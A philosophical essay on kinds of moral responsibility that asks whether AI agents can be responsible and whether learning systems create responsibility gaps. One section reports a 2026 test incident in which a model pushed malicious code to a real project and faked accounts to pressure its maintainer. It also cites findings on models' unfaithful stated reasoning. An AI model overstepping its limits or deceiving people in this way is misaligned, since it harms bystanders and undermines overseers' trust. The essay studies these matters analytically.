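Hubbs is right that the demand on the mother need not be pointless. But his test also includes cases that Smith wants to exclude. A woman with a compulsion may know that she has no good reason to wash her hands again, and say so when asked, which seems to make her answerable for washing them. Hubbs treats the man's fear of spiders as a phobia and counts him as answerable for it, whereas Smith says she never had a phobia in mind and that people are not morally responsible for real ones. It is also unclear whether the mother ought to disown anything. Many people would admire her for still loving her son, and their admiration doesn't seem to depend on what reasons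 she could give. Her case therefore remains some evidence, though not proof, that attributability and answerability can occur separately.

### Compulsion and character

Even if such cases exist, it doesn't follow that attributability is a kind of responsibility. Shoemaker argues that it is, based on judgements of character such as "cowardly" and "generous". He says that these go deeper than calling someone tall, because they identify what explains a person's motives and attitudes in matters governed by norms. People also use them to decide whom to spend time with.

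Smith objects that explaining someone's behaviour is too weak a test of responsibility. Obsessive-compulsive disorder can explain a great deal about a person's motives. Others may describe the person as "neurotic" or "obsessively organised" and consider this when deciding whether to share a flat with them. Yet most people wouldn't hold the person responsible for the disorder or for what it makes them do. Smith says the same about severe depression and Tourette syndrome.

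Smith adds that people don't apply words like "cowardly" in these cases. She imagines someone who calls Joe a coward for not visiting a friend in hospital after an accident. The speaker takes it back on learning that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Smith thinks this is because calling someone a coward presupposes that they are answerable, and Joe isn't answerable for staying away.

Her objection succeeds against Shoemaker's 2011 wording, but not against his later theory, which excludes merely compulsive behaviour. On that later theory, the speaker takes back the word "coward" because Joe's absence had seemed to show that he cared more about his own comfort than about his friend, but turned out not to. The example therefore fits his theory and hers equally well.

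Compulsions are also a problem for Smith. A woman who won't touch a door handle because she is afraid of contamination seems to judge that door handles are dangerous, so the rational relations view seems to make her answerable for her fear. Smith calls this a serious concern and says she would try to show that real phobias and similar disorders lack the right connection to a person's judgements. Until someone supplies that argument, neither side can use compulsion to refute the other.

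### The carnations and the affairs

Shoemaker illustrated the difference between answerability and accountability with two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In the first, Martha drops increasingly obvious hints each year about what she wants for their anniversary. George always misses them and buys carnations, her least favourite flower. Eventually she stops hinting and no longer looks forward to the day. In the second, she finds proof that he has been having several affairs and swings a golf club at him.

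In Shoemaker's view, Martha is only disappointed about the carnations. She keeps her blame to herself, feels no resentment and doesn't want to punish George. She holds him answerable for falling short of her hopes for the marriage. When she discovers the affairs, she holds him accountable for violating the marriage's basic demands.

Smith sees only a difference in seriousness. George's conduct reflects his judgements in both cases. The carnations show that he attaches little importance to what his wife Martha likes, and the affairs show the same about being faithful to her. Smith then changes the carnation story so that Martha loses patience and bursts out, with obvious resentment, that she doesn't like carnations. Nothing about George or what he did has changed, so it would be strange if he had now become responsible in a new way.

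Smith is right about these two stories. George is an ordinary man who can weigh reasons and sympathise with his wife, so the stories can't show that one kind of responsibility requires a capacity that another doesn't. Shoemaker's later theory also doesn't require us to treat the stories so differently. Ignoring someone's hints for years is a slight, so Martha could fittingly be angry about the flowers as well, and her resignation would mean only that she wasn't angry.

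Smith's claim that there is only one kind of responsibility also requires the responses to a failing to be alike. She places disappointment, resentment and open reproach on a single continuum, and says the appropriate point on it depends on the seriousness of the failing, the relationship between the people and perhaps the critic's own moral standing. She accepts that a sufficiently different response would need stricter conditions. If being responsible meant deserving eternal damnation, for example, far fewer people would be responsible. Her claim therefore depends on whether anger, like damnation, requires something that milder criticism doesn't.

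Many philosophers think accountability is a distinct kind of responsibility because blame can hurt people, and hurting people needs a justification. Rudy-Hiller argues in *It's (almost) all about desert* that disagreement about deserved harm is the most basic dispute in the field. Shoemaker sets anger apart for a different reason. He holds that anger aims at acknowledgement and that the pain of giving it is a side effect. For him, accountability is distinct because acknowledgement requires empathy.

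### Anger at people who will never listen

In his review of Shoemaker's book, Matthew Talbert doubts that anger needs a target who can acknowledge it. He points to committed Mafiosi, torturers and slave-owners. Nobody expects them to be moved by their victims' anger, but that anger doesn't seem out of place. Shoemaker can say that a hardened Mafioso who isn't a psychopath still has a "dormant capacity" for empathy. Talbert replies that if the angry person expects no acknowledgement, perhaps this kind of anger doesn't essentially aim at it. People are also angry with the dead, who don't have even dormant capacities.

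Shoemaker might respond that an emotion can have an aim even when that aim can't be achieved. Fear makes a trapped person want to run even if there is nowhere to go, and anger might likewise make people want an apology from a dead man. But then a psychopath's inability to apologise wouldn't make anger at him unfitting either. Shoemaker himself separates whether an emotion fits from whether expressing it is useful. If anger presents someone as having slighted another person, it ought to fit whenever they did, even if they can't be brought to see it.

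A better defence is that psychopaths can't slight people in the sense that matters for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this kind of argument to Levy and to Shoemaker's 2011 article. Failing to respect someone isn't always the same as disrespecting them. A toddler who kicks a visitor, for instance, fails to respect her but doesn't treat her with contempt. Disrespect that deserves blame may require being able to understand the norms one violates.

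This is hard to extend to a man who burns someone because he knows it hurts and enjoys watching them suffer. Talbert suggests that being treated with unjustifiable cruelty by another intelligent being is enough to make an anger-like response fitting, and that this response is a form of blame. His argument is the stronger one on this point.

Talbert has a related doubt about answerability. On Shoemaker's theory, disdain for a psychopath's cruelty can be fitting even when disapproval of his judgement isn't. Talbert finds this odd, because most people who call someone cruel also disapprove of them, partly for the judgements they are inclined to make. He recognises that Shoemaker isn't very concerned with which word people use for which emotion. But in *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), he argues more broadly that Shoemaker's competence requirements are not well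 motivated. The three kinds of responsibility are distinct partly because each requires a different competence, so if those requirements are unjustified, it may be impossible to distinguish the kinds in Shoemaker's way.

Shoemaker and Smith also mean different things by answerability. For Shoemaker, a person is answerable for an action only if they can see the reasons against it as well as the reasons for it. For Smith, it is enough that the action reflected the person's judgement about reasons, however limited that judgement was. A psychopath could therefore be answerable in Smith's sense but not in Shoemaker's.

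### Why three?

Christopher Bennett is sympathetic to the idea that there are several kinds of responsibility, but doubts that Shoemaker has found the right ones. Bennett calls the division into three families of emotion "too cut-and-dried". Shoemaker describes these emotions as universal parts of human psychology, a claim that needs support from psychological research. His book mostly appeals to how people would react to particular cases, and Bennett considers this anecdotal.

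Bennett shows what the scheme might leave out by describing a model on which people incur guilt just by intentionally doing something forbidden, whatever their attitude. A father is arguing with his daughter about her staying out late when he glances at his phone and sees an urgent email about a serious problem with his work. He tells her to get the hell out. This is completely unlike him, and he doesn't lack regard for her. All the same, he has treated her in a way that she has a right never to be treated by her father. Bennett also mentions Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who hits a child despite keeping to the speed limit and maintaining his brakes. Williams thought that the driver bears some form of responsibility, although there was nothing wrong with his will. (Maximilian Kiener has since proposed a different condition for answerability, which doesn't require fault.)

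Bennett also asks how the emotions in Shoemaker's account can fit or fail to fit anything, since Shoemaker says they don't contain claims about the world. If admiration doesn't involve a claim that a person is good, it is hard to see how it could be inaccurate, or why it should be the opposite of disdain. Bennett would rather defend the focus on quality of will on ethical grounds, as part of a valuable way of living together as equals. People who feel gratitude or indignation treat the other person as a member of their community under shared standards, whereas admiration and disdain keep the person at a distance.

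In his later work, Shoemaker accepts that the approach he favours requires "down and dirty empirical work" on human emotions. He also argues that hurt feelings don't belong to any of his three families of emotions. A woman who thinks of a man as a good friend may feel hurt when she sees that he has thrown away her present, even if he regards her as a slight acquaintance, meant no harm and did nothing unreasonable. Shoemaker says that hurt feelings are neither blame nor praise, but still seem to be a way of holding someone responsible, since they respond to a person's attitudes and can call for an apology.

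Bennett's criticism therefore weakens the case for exactly three kinds of responsibility, but it doesn't support Smith's claim that there is only one. The lorry driver's accident doesn't reflect any judgement of his about reasons, so if he is responsible in some moral sense, Smith's test doesn't cover that sense either.

### What difference it makes in practice

For ordinary adults doing their jobs, the two theories usually recommend similar treatment. Suppose the curator in the melanoma case thought carefully about what makes a good collection of images, decided size mattered more than variety, and was wrong. Shoemaker would say the curator is answerable for a poor judgement, but that anger isn't fitting unless the curator also showed poor regard for patients. Smith would say an honest mistake is a less serious failing than indifference and calls for a milder response. On both theories,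 the hospital should ask the curator for an explanation and shouldn't treat the mistake as contempt.

An investigator would look for different things under each theory. On Smith's view, the investigator mainly asks whether each person's actions reflected their own judgement about what mattered. If they did, the person is open to criticism, and the investigator only has to decide how much. On Shoemaker's view, the investigator needs separate evidence about judgement and regard. This is more work, but it discourages people from assuming that anyone who can't justify a decision didn't care.

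Smith's view is stricter about failures to notice. A curator who never thought about dark skin can't escape criticism just by saying so, because what people notice often reflects what they think is important. The curator would need to show that the oversight had some other cause, such as a supplier who falsely described the collection as balanced.

Some philosophers accept that there are several kinds of responsibility but study only accountability, because it is the kind that seems to involve sanctions. Shoemaker finds this baffling, since people sometimes reorganise their whole lives in response to other people's characters. Similarly, a hospital deciding whether to buy from the same company again may not want to punish the manager who concealed the problem with dark skin, but it needs to know whether the manager is the kind of person who would do it again.

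The choice between the theories matters most for people who have some of the relevant capacities and not others. On Smith's view, if the man with an intellectual disability who left his sister's bicycle in the rain is not answerable, his sister has no basis for resentment. If he is answerable, he is open in principle to every kind of moral criticism, although his disability may be a good reason to be lenient. Shoemaker's theory allows his sister to be angry without criticising his reasoning. Separating the two responses may be a more accurate way to treat him than a single verdict, even if Talbert is right that anger doesn't require empathy.

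## Can a machine learning system itself be responsible in any of these senses?

The classifier in the melanoma case turns a photograph into one of two labels. It has no view about cancer or patients, so nobody could sensibly blame it. Large language models are a harder case. Developers train them to predict text and then train them further to be useful. Models with access to software tools, called agents, can carry out long tasks. When an agent does damage, it can produce an explanation and an apology.

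A test that went wrong in July 2026 raises this question. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was measuring how well several models could hack by having them try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the conduct of the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI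 Test* (2026) quotes AISI's admission that its design choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree.

Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". If a person had done the same, others would think less of them, ask for their reasons and be angry. Whether any of these responses suits a model depends partly on what the model can do. (Researchers often write that a model "reasons" or "believes" something. Usually their evidence is the text it produces, which doesn't settle whether it has a mind.)

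### Character without cares

In Shoemaker's theory, attributability requires cares and commitments that make up a character. Language models do have stable tendencies, since a model's weights normally stay fixed after release and the same habits can appear in thousands of conversations. When Anthropic reviewed four other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems, it found recurring "biased reasoning", a tendency to disregard or misread evidence that the model was on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Watson would call "reckless" an aretaic word, and here it describes a pattern across several situations.

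A stable tendency isn't enough for attributability, since a car that always pulls to the left has one. Cares, in Shoemaker's sense, are emotional dispositions. A model may keep working on a task despite obstacles, but that persistence alone doesn't show that it cares about the task.

Commitments may be easier for a machine to have, because they are views about what is worth doing and don't obviously require emotion. But it is hard to work out what a model is committed to. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, although the model and the task were the same in all of them. People are inconsistent too, but they usually remember their lapses and have to live with them, whereas a model may keep nothing from one run to the next. Lasting commitments are more plausible in agents that run for a long time, remember past interactions and adapt to them, which are the focus of *A Pragmatic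 View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025).

"Dishonest" can therefore accurately describe what Mythos 5 did without being a judgement of its character in Watson's sense. The description fits because the fake accounts could only work by deceiving someone. AISI investigated the incident as a failure of alignment, which it defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. That is a standard for something people have made, even if some failures to meet it resemble vices.

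### Reasons on request

For Shoemaker, a person is answerable only if they can see the reasons against an action as well as the reasons for it. Language models can list reasons on both sides of almost anything, but it is less clear that the reasons they list affect what they do.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated reruns of the incident, carried out for AISI. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. AISI reports that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, though newer Claude models attacked less.

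The model may still be answerable despite this gap between what it says and what it does. A man who says that stealing is wrong and then steals is fully answerable for the theft, but we assume that his belief had some influence and that something else outweighed it. If a model produces the sentence "this would harm a real person" only when someone asks, and the thought doesn't otherwise affect what it does, then it hasn't weighed that reason. The experiments don't establish whether the reason was outweighed or never weighed, but the latter is more plausible when supplying the missing fact doesn't change the model's behavior.

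The incident also raises the question of whether the model met the knowledge condition. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers were unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". A person who reasonably thought that everyone involved was simulated would have an excuse, but not one who thought so on flimsy grounds because it let them finish the job. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, but they don't try to decide whether the model had an excuse.

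In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested directly whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that led to its answer. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, but the invalid justifications in AISI's tests suggest that newer models still have this problem.

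Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined a model's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

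Champagne raised the same worry about robots earlier, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*. Engineers can build a robot in which one component performs the task and another generates explanations. The explaining component may be very good at winning people's trust even if it doesn't accurately describe how the other one works.

Haidt's research on moral attitudes suggests that people also invent reasons afterwards, but they are still answerable. So unfaithful explanations don't prove that a model can't weigh reasons, though they do remove the most obvious evidence that it can. They also make asking a model for its reasons less useful. When a doctor explains a decision, her colleagues learn something, however imperfectly, about how she will decide next time. A model's explanation helps people predict its decisions only after someone has checked the explanation against what the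 model actually does.

Hubbs's petty thief could disown the theft by admitting that he had no good reason for it. A model can write the same admission, but if its weights don't change and it keeps no memory of the exchange, the admission can't affect its later behavior, so the developer has to change that behavior.

### Knowing that something hurts

Accountability in Shoemaker's sense requires empathy, which involves both seeing other people's interests as possible reasons for oneself and being able to come to feel what they feel. Language models are often good at describing what will upset someone, but so are some psychopaths, and Shoemaker doesn't regard that knowledge as empathy.

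The evidence on the first part is the same as for answerability. Mythos 5 could identify the harm to the maintainer but often attacked anyway. On the second part, there is no agreed test of whether a machine feels anything. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, summarises the view of the philosopher Christian List, who is unusually open to responsible machines. List thinks an artificial system could be responsible if it can make moral judgements and act on them, can get the relevant information and has enough control over its choices. But List holds that the artificial agents we can currently build lack phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be one. If that is right, they can't feel what a victim feels, and by Shoemaker's standard they aren't accountable.

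The result is less certain on rival theories. Talbert thinks anger doesn't depend on its target's having empathy. He might still deny that a model can treat anyone with contempt, but only on the ground that it makes no real judgements about people's interests. For Smith, whether it makes such judgements would settle every kind of responsibility at once. Shoemaker's three-part theory allows for a future system that weighs reasons well and feels nothing. People could therefore criticise the system for its judgement but not resent it.

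### Tigard's proposal

Daniel Tigard doesn't think a list of missing capacities settles whether a machine can be responsible. His paper *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) describes two ways of understanding responsibility. On the first, responsibility is a property of the agent, so we check whether the agent has the right features and respond accordingly. On the second, it is a process. Our practice of holding others responsible comes first, and who is responsible depends mainly on our attitudes and habits of response. Tigard places the two views at either end of a spectrum and avoids settling on one, but his argument relies heavily on the second.

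Tigard accepts that machines lack what he calls natural moral agency, which he reserves for fully functioning adult human beings, but he argues that our practices can adapt to machines anyway. He suggests that an artificial system with one of the relevant features could be responsible in that respect, like Shoemaker's marginal agents. We can also hold a system to account by imposing consequences, such as restricting what it may do or correcting it so that it behaves better. He points out that governments fine corporations, although it is implausible that a corporation itself feels remorse. He adds that such methods are less likely to work on a system that has surpassed human intelligence.

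This departs considerably from Shoemaker, as Tigard admits. For Shoemaker, the anger involved in accountability seeks acknowledgement, whereas Tigard keeps the consequences without the acknowledgement. In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, a reply to Champagne, Tigard (2021) stresses that Shoemaker was investigating human beings and takes the blame for any distortion of his theory. Tigard also says there that AI systems are not candidates for the kinds of responsibility that people ascribe to each other.

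### Is correction a form of accountability?

Tigard's version may seem closer to Watson's, which treats accountability as a matter of sanctions, but Watson also thought it unfair to sanction someone who had no reasonable opportunity to avoid the sanction. It seems out of place to ask whether Mythos 5 had a fair chance to avoid retraining, because a sanction has to be bad for whoever receives it, and there is little reason to think that retraining is bad for a model. Champagne makes this objection, citing Robert Sparrow's argument that a target of punishment must be able to suffer.

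Restricting and correcting a machine learning system belong to what Strawson called the objective attitude. They are not enough to hold the system accountable, just as a shopkeeper who recalibrates faulty scales does not hold the scales accountable.

Tigard could best reply that parents correct small children before the children are responsible, and that this is partly how children become responsible. He does draw on the idea that machines might develop morally from the bottom up, through experience. However, parents also tell children why hitting is wrong, and expect them eventually to recognise the reason for themselves. In doing so, they treat the child as a future participant in moral relationships. Whether training a model could ever be like this depends on whether models can develop the capacity to act on reasons.

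The law sometimes imposes consequences on things without assuming they have minds. Leibo and colleagues describe how a court can arrest a ship and let people sue it directly. If the owners don't appear, the court can order the ship or its cargo sold to pay for the damage. The practice arose because owners were often abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Leibo and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents that earn money to pay for their own servers and might outlive their owners. A court could seize such an agent's funds or "arrest" its software. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community can assign separately, so a community could make an AI agent subject to sanctions without deciding whether the agent is conscious.

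This could be a sensible way to compensate people, but it is a form of legal liability. The sale of a ship gives the injured party money but no explanation or apology. Calling the arrangement "accountability" would hide that these are still missing.

### Being held responsible and being responsible

Champagne's main objection is that treating machines as responsible doesn't make them so. He imagines a traveller in China whom officials wrongly accuse of spying. They ask where a secret briefcase is, and the traveller truthfully says he doesn't know. State television broadcasts the story, and more than a billion people blame him. Their blame can't make him guilty or give him the knowledge he lacks. Champagne argues that a robot likewise lacks the mental states that would make it blameworthy, even if its answers are indistinguishable from a capable person's.

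The example refutes the crude view that whoever people blame is responsible, but it is less effective against a more careful version of the process view. Our practice of blaming includes withdrawing blame when we learn that someone had an excuse, so by the practice's own standards the billion viewers are wrong about the traveller. But this defence also creates a problem for Tigard, because if the practice requires people to stop resenting anyone who turns out to have no ill will, it presumably also requires them to stop resenting a machine that turns out to have no will.

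Champagne's other main example works less well. A woman in Quebec worked as a nurse for 20 years before officials discovered that she was an impostor. Even if she did the job competently, Champagne says, it matters to people that she wasn't a real nurse. But a person is a real nurse largely because an official body has licensed them, and Leibo and colleagues likewise think of personhood as a status that a community confers. The disagreement depends on whether moral responsibility is more like being a nurse or more like knowing where a briefcase is. It seems more like knowing where a briefcase is, because it depends on what a person knew, intended and cared about, even if communities decide what to do about it.

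### Can something trained by optimisation follow a norm?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that better models won't change the answer, because the way developers train them rules out responding to norms. A norm here is a standard, such as "don't assert what you have no evidence for", that applies even in situations no rule-writer foresaw. According to Sarma, a system governed by norms must hold to some boundaries no matter what it could gain by crossing them. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross one, and not merely because stopping scores higher than continuing.

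Sarma criticizes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a single number, and training adjusts the first model to raise that number. This puts everything people value on one scale. In Sarma's example, if factual accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Such a system also cannot really stop, because a refusal is only another output that scored well. Sarma argues that this design predictably produces flattery, invented legal citations and unfaithful reasoning, and that further training cannot remove them.

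The argument rests on a hasty inference from how a model was trained to how it works. Developers use the score during training, but in ordinary use a language model computes the probabilities of possible next words without reference to any reward. A process that maximises one quantity can also produce something that doesn't maximise it, as when natural selection, which favours reproduction, produced people who use contraception.

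Sarma also cites "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, as evidence that the model's refusals were never real boundaries. But people abandon their principles under threats and bribes, and we don't conclude that they never had any. Sarma answers that people have a different architecture, with an internal alarm that can interrupt everything else. Yet Sarma concedes that no outside observer can conclusively establish that any system, even a biological one, has this alarm. So models' failures can't by themselves show that people have something models lack.

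Even if Sarma is right, that doesn't rule out answerability as Shoemaker defines it. A person who weighs every consideration against every other and treats nothing as absolutely forbidden may be untrustworthy, but others can still ask why they weighed things as they did.

Gogoshin argues instead that people hold each other responsible by a much lower standard than philosophers suppose. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. The friend's resentment makes him less likely to do it again because it stings, not because it gives him a new reason to keep promises, since he already knew that he should. Gogoshin concludes that blame and praise reflect and shape only behaviour, because nobody can observe another person's reasons directly. On this view, a robot that reliably followed moral rules, if engineers could build one, would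 meet the same standard and count as responsible.

This underestimates how much people care about the attitudes behind behaviour. Someone whose hand has been trodden on wants to know whether it was an accident or an act of contempt. We can't observe contempt directly, but we look for evidence of it and change our minds when we find we were wrong. Gogoshin's standard would also have the awkward result that the machines most clearly responsible are those that reliably behave well, while a model that attacks bystanders in a fifth of its runs might not be reliable enough to count as responsible.

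### Whom do people blame?

Champagne predicts that human culture is unlikely to make room for artificial moral responsibility. Experiments suggest that many people are already willing to blame AI systems, though it isn't obvious what they mean by blame.

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments with 200 people each. Participants read about bail decisions, adapted from real cases, in which either a person or an AI program had decided or given advice, and rated that person or program on eight notions of responsibility. They blamed AI and humans to a similar degree, judged them similarly responsible in the causal sense, and expected both to justify their decisions. But they ascribed more responsibility to humans in the senses that concern present duties and future conduct. Shoemaker's theory allows an agent to be responsible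 in some senses and not others, but this pattern is odd because people blamed the machine, and on his theory blame requires the capacity that machines most clearly lack.

A second study from the same year, *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* by Lima and other colleagues, surveyed 3,559 people. Respondents wanted to punish automated agents for harm, even though they didn't attribute mental states to the agents. They also didn't believe that punishment would deter anyone or give the agents what they deserved, and they were unwilling to let the agents own assets, which the agents would need to pay a fine.

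In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha report three studies, with 1,153 participants in total, of what leads people to blame AI systems. When an algorithm's decision seemed unfair or harmful, participants blamed its designers and users more, but their blame of the AI system hardly changed. Their blame of the system depended mainly on whether they thought blaming a machine was a suitable response. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine*, found that people blame an AI system more when they see it as having a humanlike mind.

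All four studies predate the agents of 2026, and they mostly measured people's reactions to short written scenarios. They still count against treating ordinary people's blame of machines as a reliable guide to whether machines are responsible. People normally get angrier at someone as evidence grows that the person acted unfairly. If their blame of a machine barely changes with such evidence, it probably serves a different purpose, such as identifying the machine as a cause of the harm or expressing frustration that the harm happened.

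Agreement would not settle whether the blame is fitting, either. Anger at Mythos 5 is fitting only if the model had some regard, or lack of regard, for the maintainer it tried to deceive, and AISI's findings don't establish that it did. The maintainer might understandably be angry anyway, and could direct the anger at people who can acknowledge it. Blaming only the model would understate the responsibility of AISI's staff, who left the test connected to the internet, and of Anthropic's staff, who trained a model that used the connection.

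## Does machine learning leave harms for which no one is responsible?

Some philosophers argue that if a machine isn't responsible for the harm it causes, there may be nobody who is, because no person could control or foresee what the machine would do. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gave this problem its name.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

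Matthias thinks a machine that keeps learning while in use fits neither case. He imagines a Mars rover that stores images of the ground it has crossed, notes how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to plan its route. Suppose the rover drives into a hole. No operator told it to go there, and the programmer can say that the method was suitable and worked as intended. The rover relied on experience it gathered after landing.

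In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally be a war crime. He rules out the designers because they built the weapon to choose for itself, the commanding officer because the officer couldn't control its choice, and the weapon because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

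1. Some learning systems cause harm in ways that no person controls or can foresee.
2. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
3. So there are harms from these systems for which no person is responsible.
4. The systems are not responsible either.
5. Someone ought to be responsible for at least some of these harms.
6. So there is a responsibility gap.

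The harms would only be accidents if no one ought to be responsible for them. Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, such as when an operator on Earth loses a remote-controlled rover because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, and that society bears the cost.

Sparrow thinks armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for unjust killings. But Matthias thinks people won't give up learning machines, so morality and law will have to adapt.

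### What kind of responsibility is missing?

Matthias says that calling a person responsible means either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or that others can rightly resent, thank, censure or praise her. These two senses are close to answerability and accountability, respectively. He requires control and knowledge for both, without considering whether both senses need them equally.

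The requirement that someone could have foreseen the harm is most plausible for accountability, because of Watson's point about unfair sanctions. It is less plausible for answerability, because a hospital manager who couldn't have foreseen a missed melanoma can still explain why she bought the classifier and what test results she asked for. Attributability depends even less on foreseeing the harm. If a developer sells a medical tool without testing it, that choice reflects badly on the developer whether or not anyone gets hurt.

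What people feel is missing also depends on the harm. After a war crime, they want someone to condemn. A healthy patient wrongly told he has cancer may care more about getting an explanation and help.

The claim that no one can foresee the harm is also ambiguous, because it could refer to a particular harm or to a kind of harm. A driver who shuts his eyes on a busy street is responsible if he hits someone, because he can foresee that he may do so, even if he can't foresee whom he will hit. In the melanoma case, the developer could have predicted that a classifier trained mostly on light skin would miss cancers on dark skin, even though nobody could have predicted which lesion it would get wrong.

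Matthias partly recognises this. One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. He says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but treats this as separate from responsibility for the particular failure. He also says it doesn't help to know that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, because this doesn't rule out errors. Yet people are often responsible for risks they know only as statistics. A drug company can't tell which patient will have a bad reaction, but it must still find out how common the reaction is and warn doctors.

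The argument is therefore strongest for harms that remain after everyone has taken reasonable care. Matthias describes a system that screens for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this led to more false alarms. If they did this well and were open about the system's limits, they don't deserve blame for a false alarm.

Even when no one is responsible for a harm caused by a machine, there may be no responsibility gap. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which there is a gap only if something with minimal agency, such as a machine, did the harmful thing, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same would have been responsible. A careful pathologist who misread an ambiguous slide wouldn't deserve blame, so there is no gap when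 a machine makes a similar error. A drone that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender is a better candidate for a gap, since a pilot who ignored clear signs of surrender would be guilty of a serious wrong.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several problems. They distinguish four, which match the three senses of responsibility only in part:

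| Gap | What is missing | Example | Closest sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame for wrongdoing | A crash involving an automated driving system that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Accountability (moral) |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to each other | A doctor who can't explain a diagnosis made with software | Answerability |
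| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to a forum, such as a court or parliament | A state whose private contractor can't or won't explain errors in its welfare system | Accountability (institutional) |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to carry them out | A manager who sincerely believes that limiting her product's harms isn't her job | None of the three; responsibility as a role or duty |

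The names can be misleading, because "moral accountability" here means explaining oneself, which is answerability. None of the four gaps is a gap in attributability. That makes sense, because if a harm shows nothing about anyone's character, nobody has been denied anything they could reasonably demand.

The gaps have different causes. A diagnostic model may be too complex for even its designers to explain, whereas a welfare contractor may be able to explain its software but prefer to keep it secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that large organisations can create gaps without using machine learning. Da Silva objects that grouping such different problems together invites confusion, because solving one may not solve the others. For example, a law that requires explanations could help citizens understand a decision without giving them redress or anyone to blame.

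A gap in active responsibility, where someone fails to see their duty, can prevent a gap in culpability. For example, if a manager thinks that limiting harm isn't her job and her product then hurts someone, her failure to see that duty may be what makes her culpable.

### Can answers or better standards close the gap?

Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Da Silva summarises the argument, some cases look like gaps only because people think of responsibility purely as accountability, but other practices, such as giving reasons, can continue when no one is to blame. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks there is no responsibility without blame, but it doesn't show that every demand can be met. If a drone kills surrendering soldiers, their families may get a full explanation from the army and still want somebody to acknowledge having wronged them.

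Others argue that the usual conditions for blame are met more often than proponents of responsibility gaps think. Da Silva's *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* (2024) discusses Peter Königs, who calls gaps a "philosophical mirage". Königs thinks a gap can arise only if the harm didn't come from carelessness or malice, and that most supposed examples involve one or the other. The melanoma case supports him, because several people could have looked for the problem. Da Silva replies that some gaps may remain. For instance, several people might each build part of an AI tool in a garage, with none of them sufficiently at fault and no company that could take the blame.

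Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that there will be harms with no culprit, but don't think this is new or necessarily wrong. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. In their view, society may use a risky technology if it reduces the overall risk, minimises the risk to each person, and keeps failures as rare as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes we know what reasonable care is. Engineers have well-established standards for bridges, but it is much less clear what a developer should foresee when many companies influence how a system behaves. This serious practical problem makes blame hard to establish, but it doesn't show that nobody deserves it.

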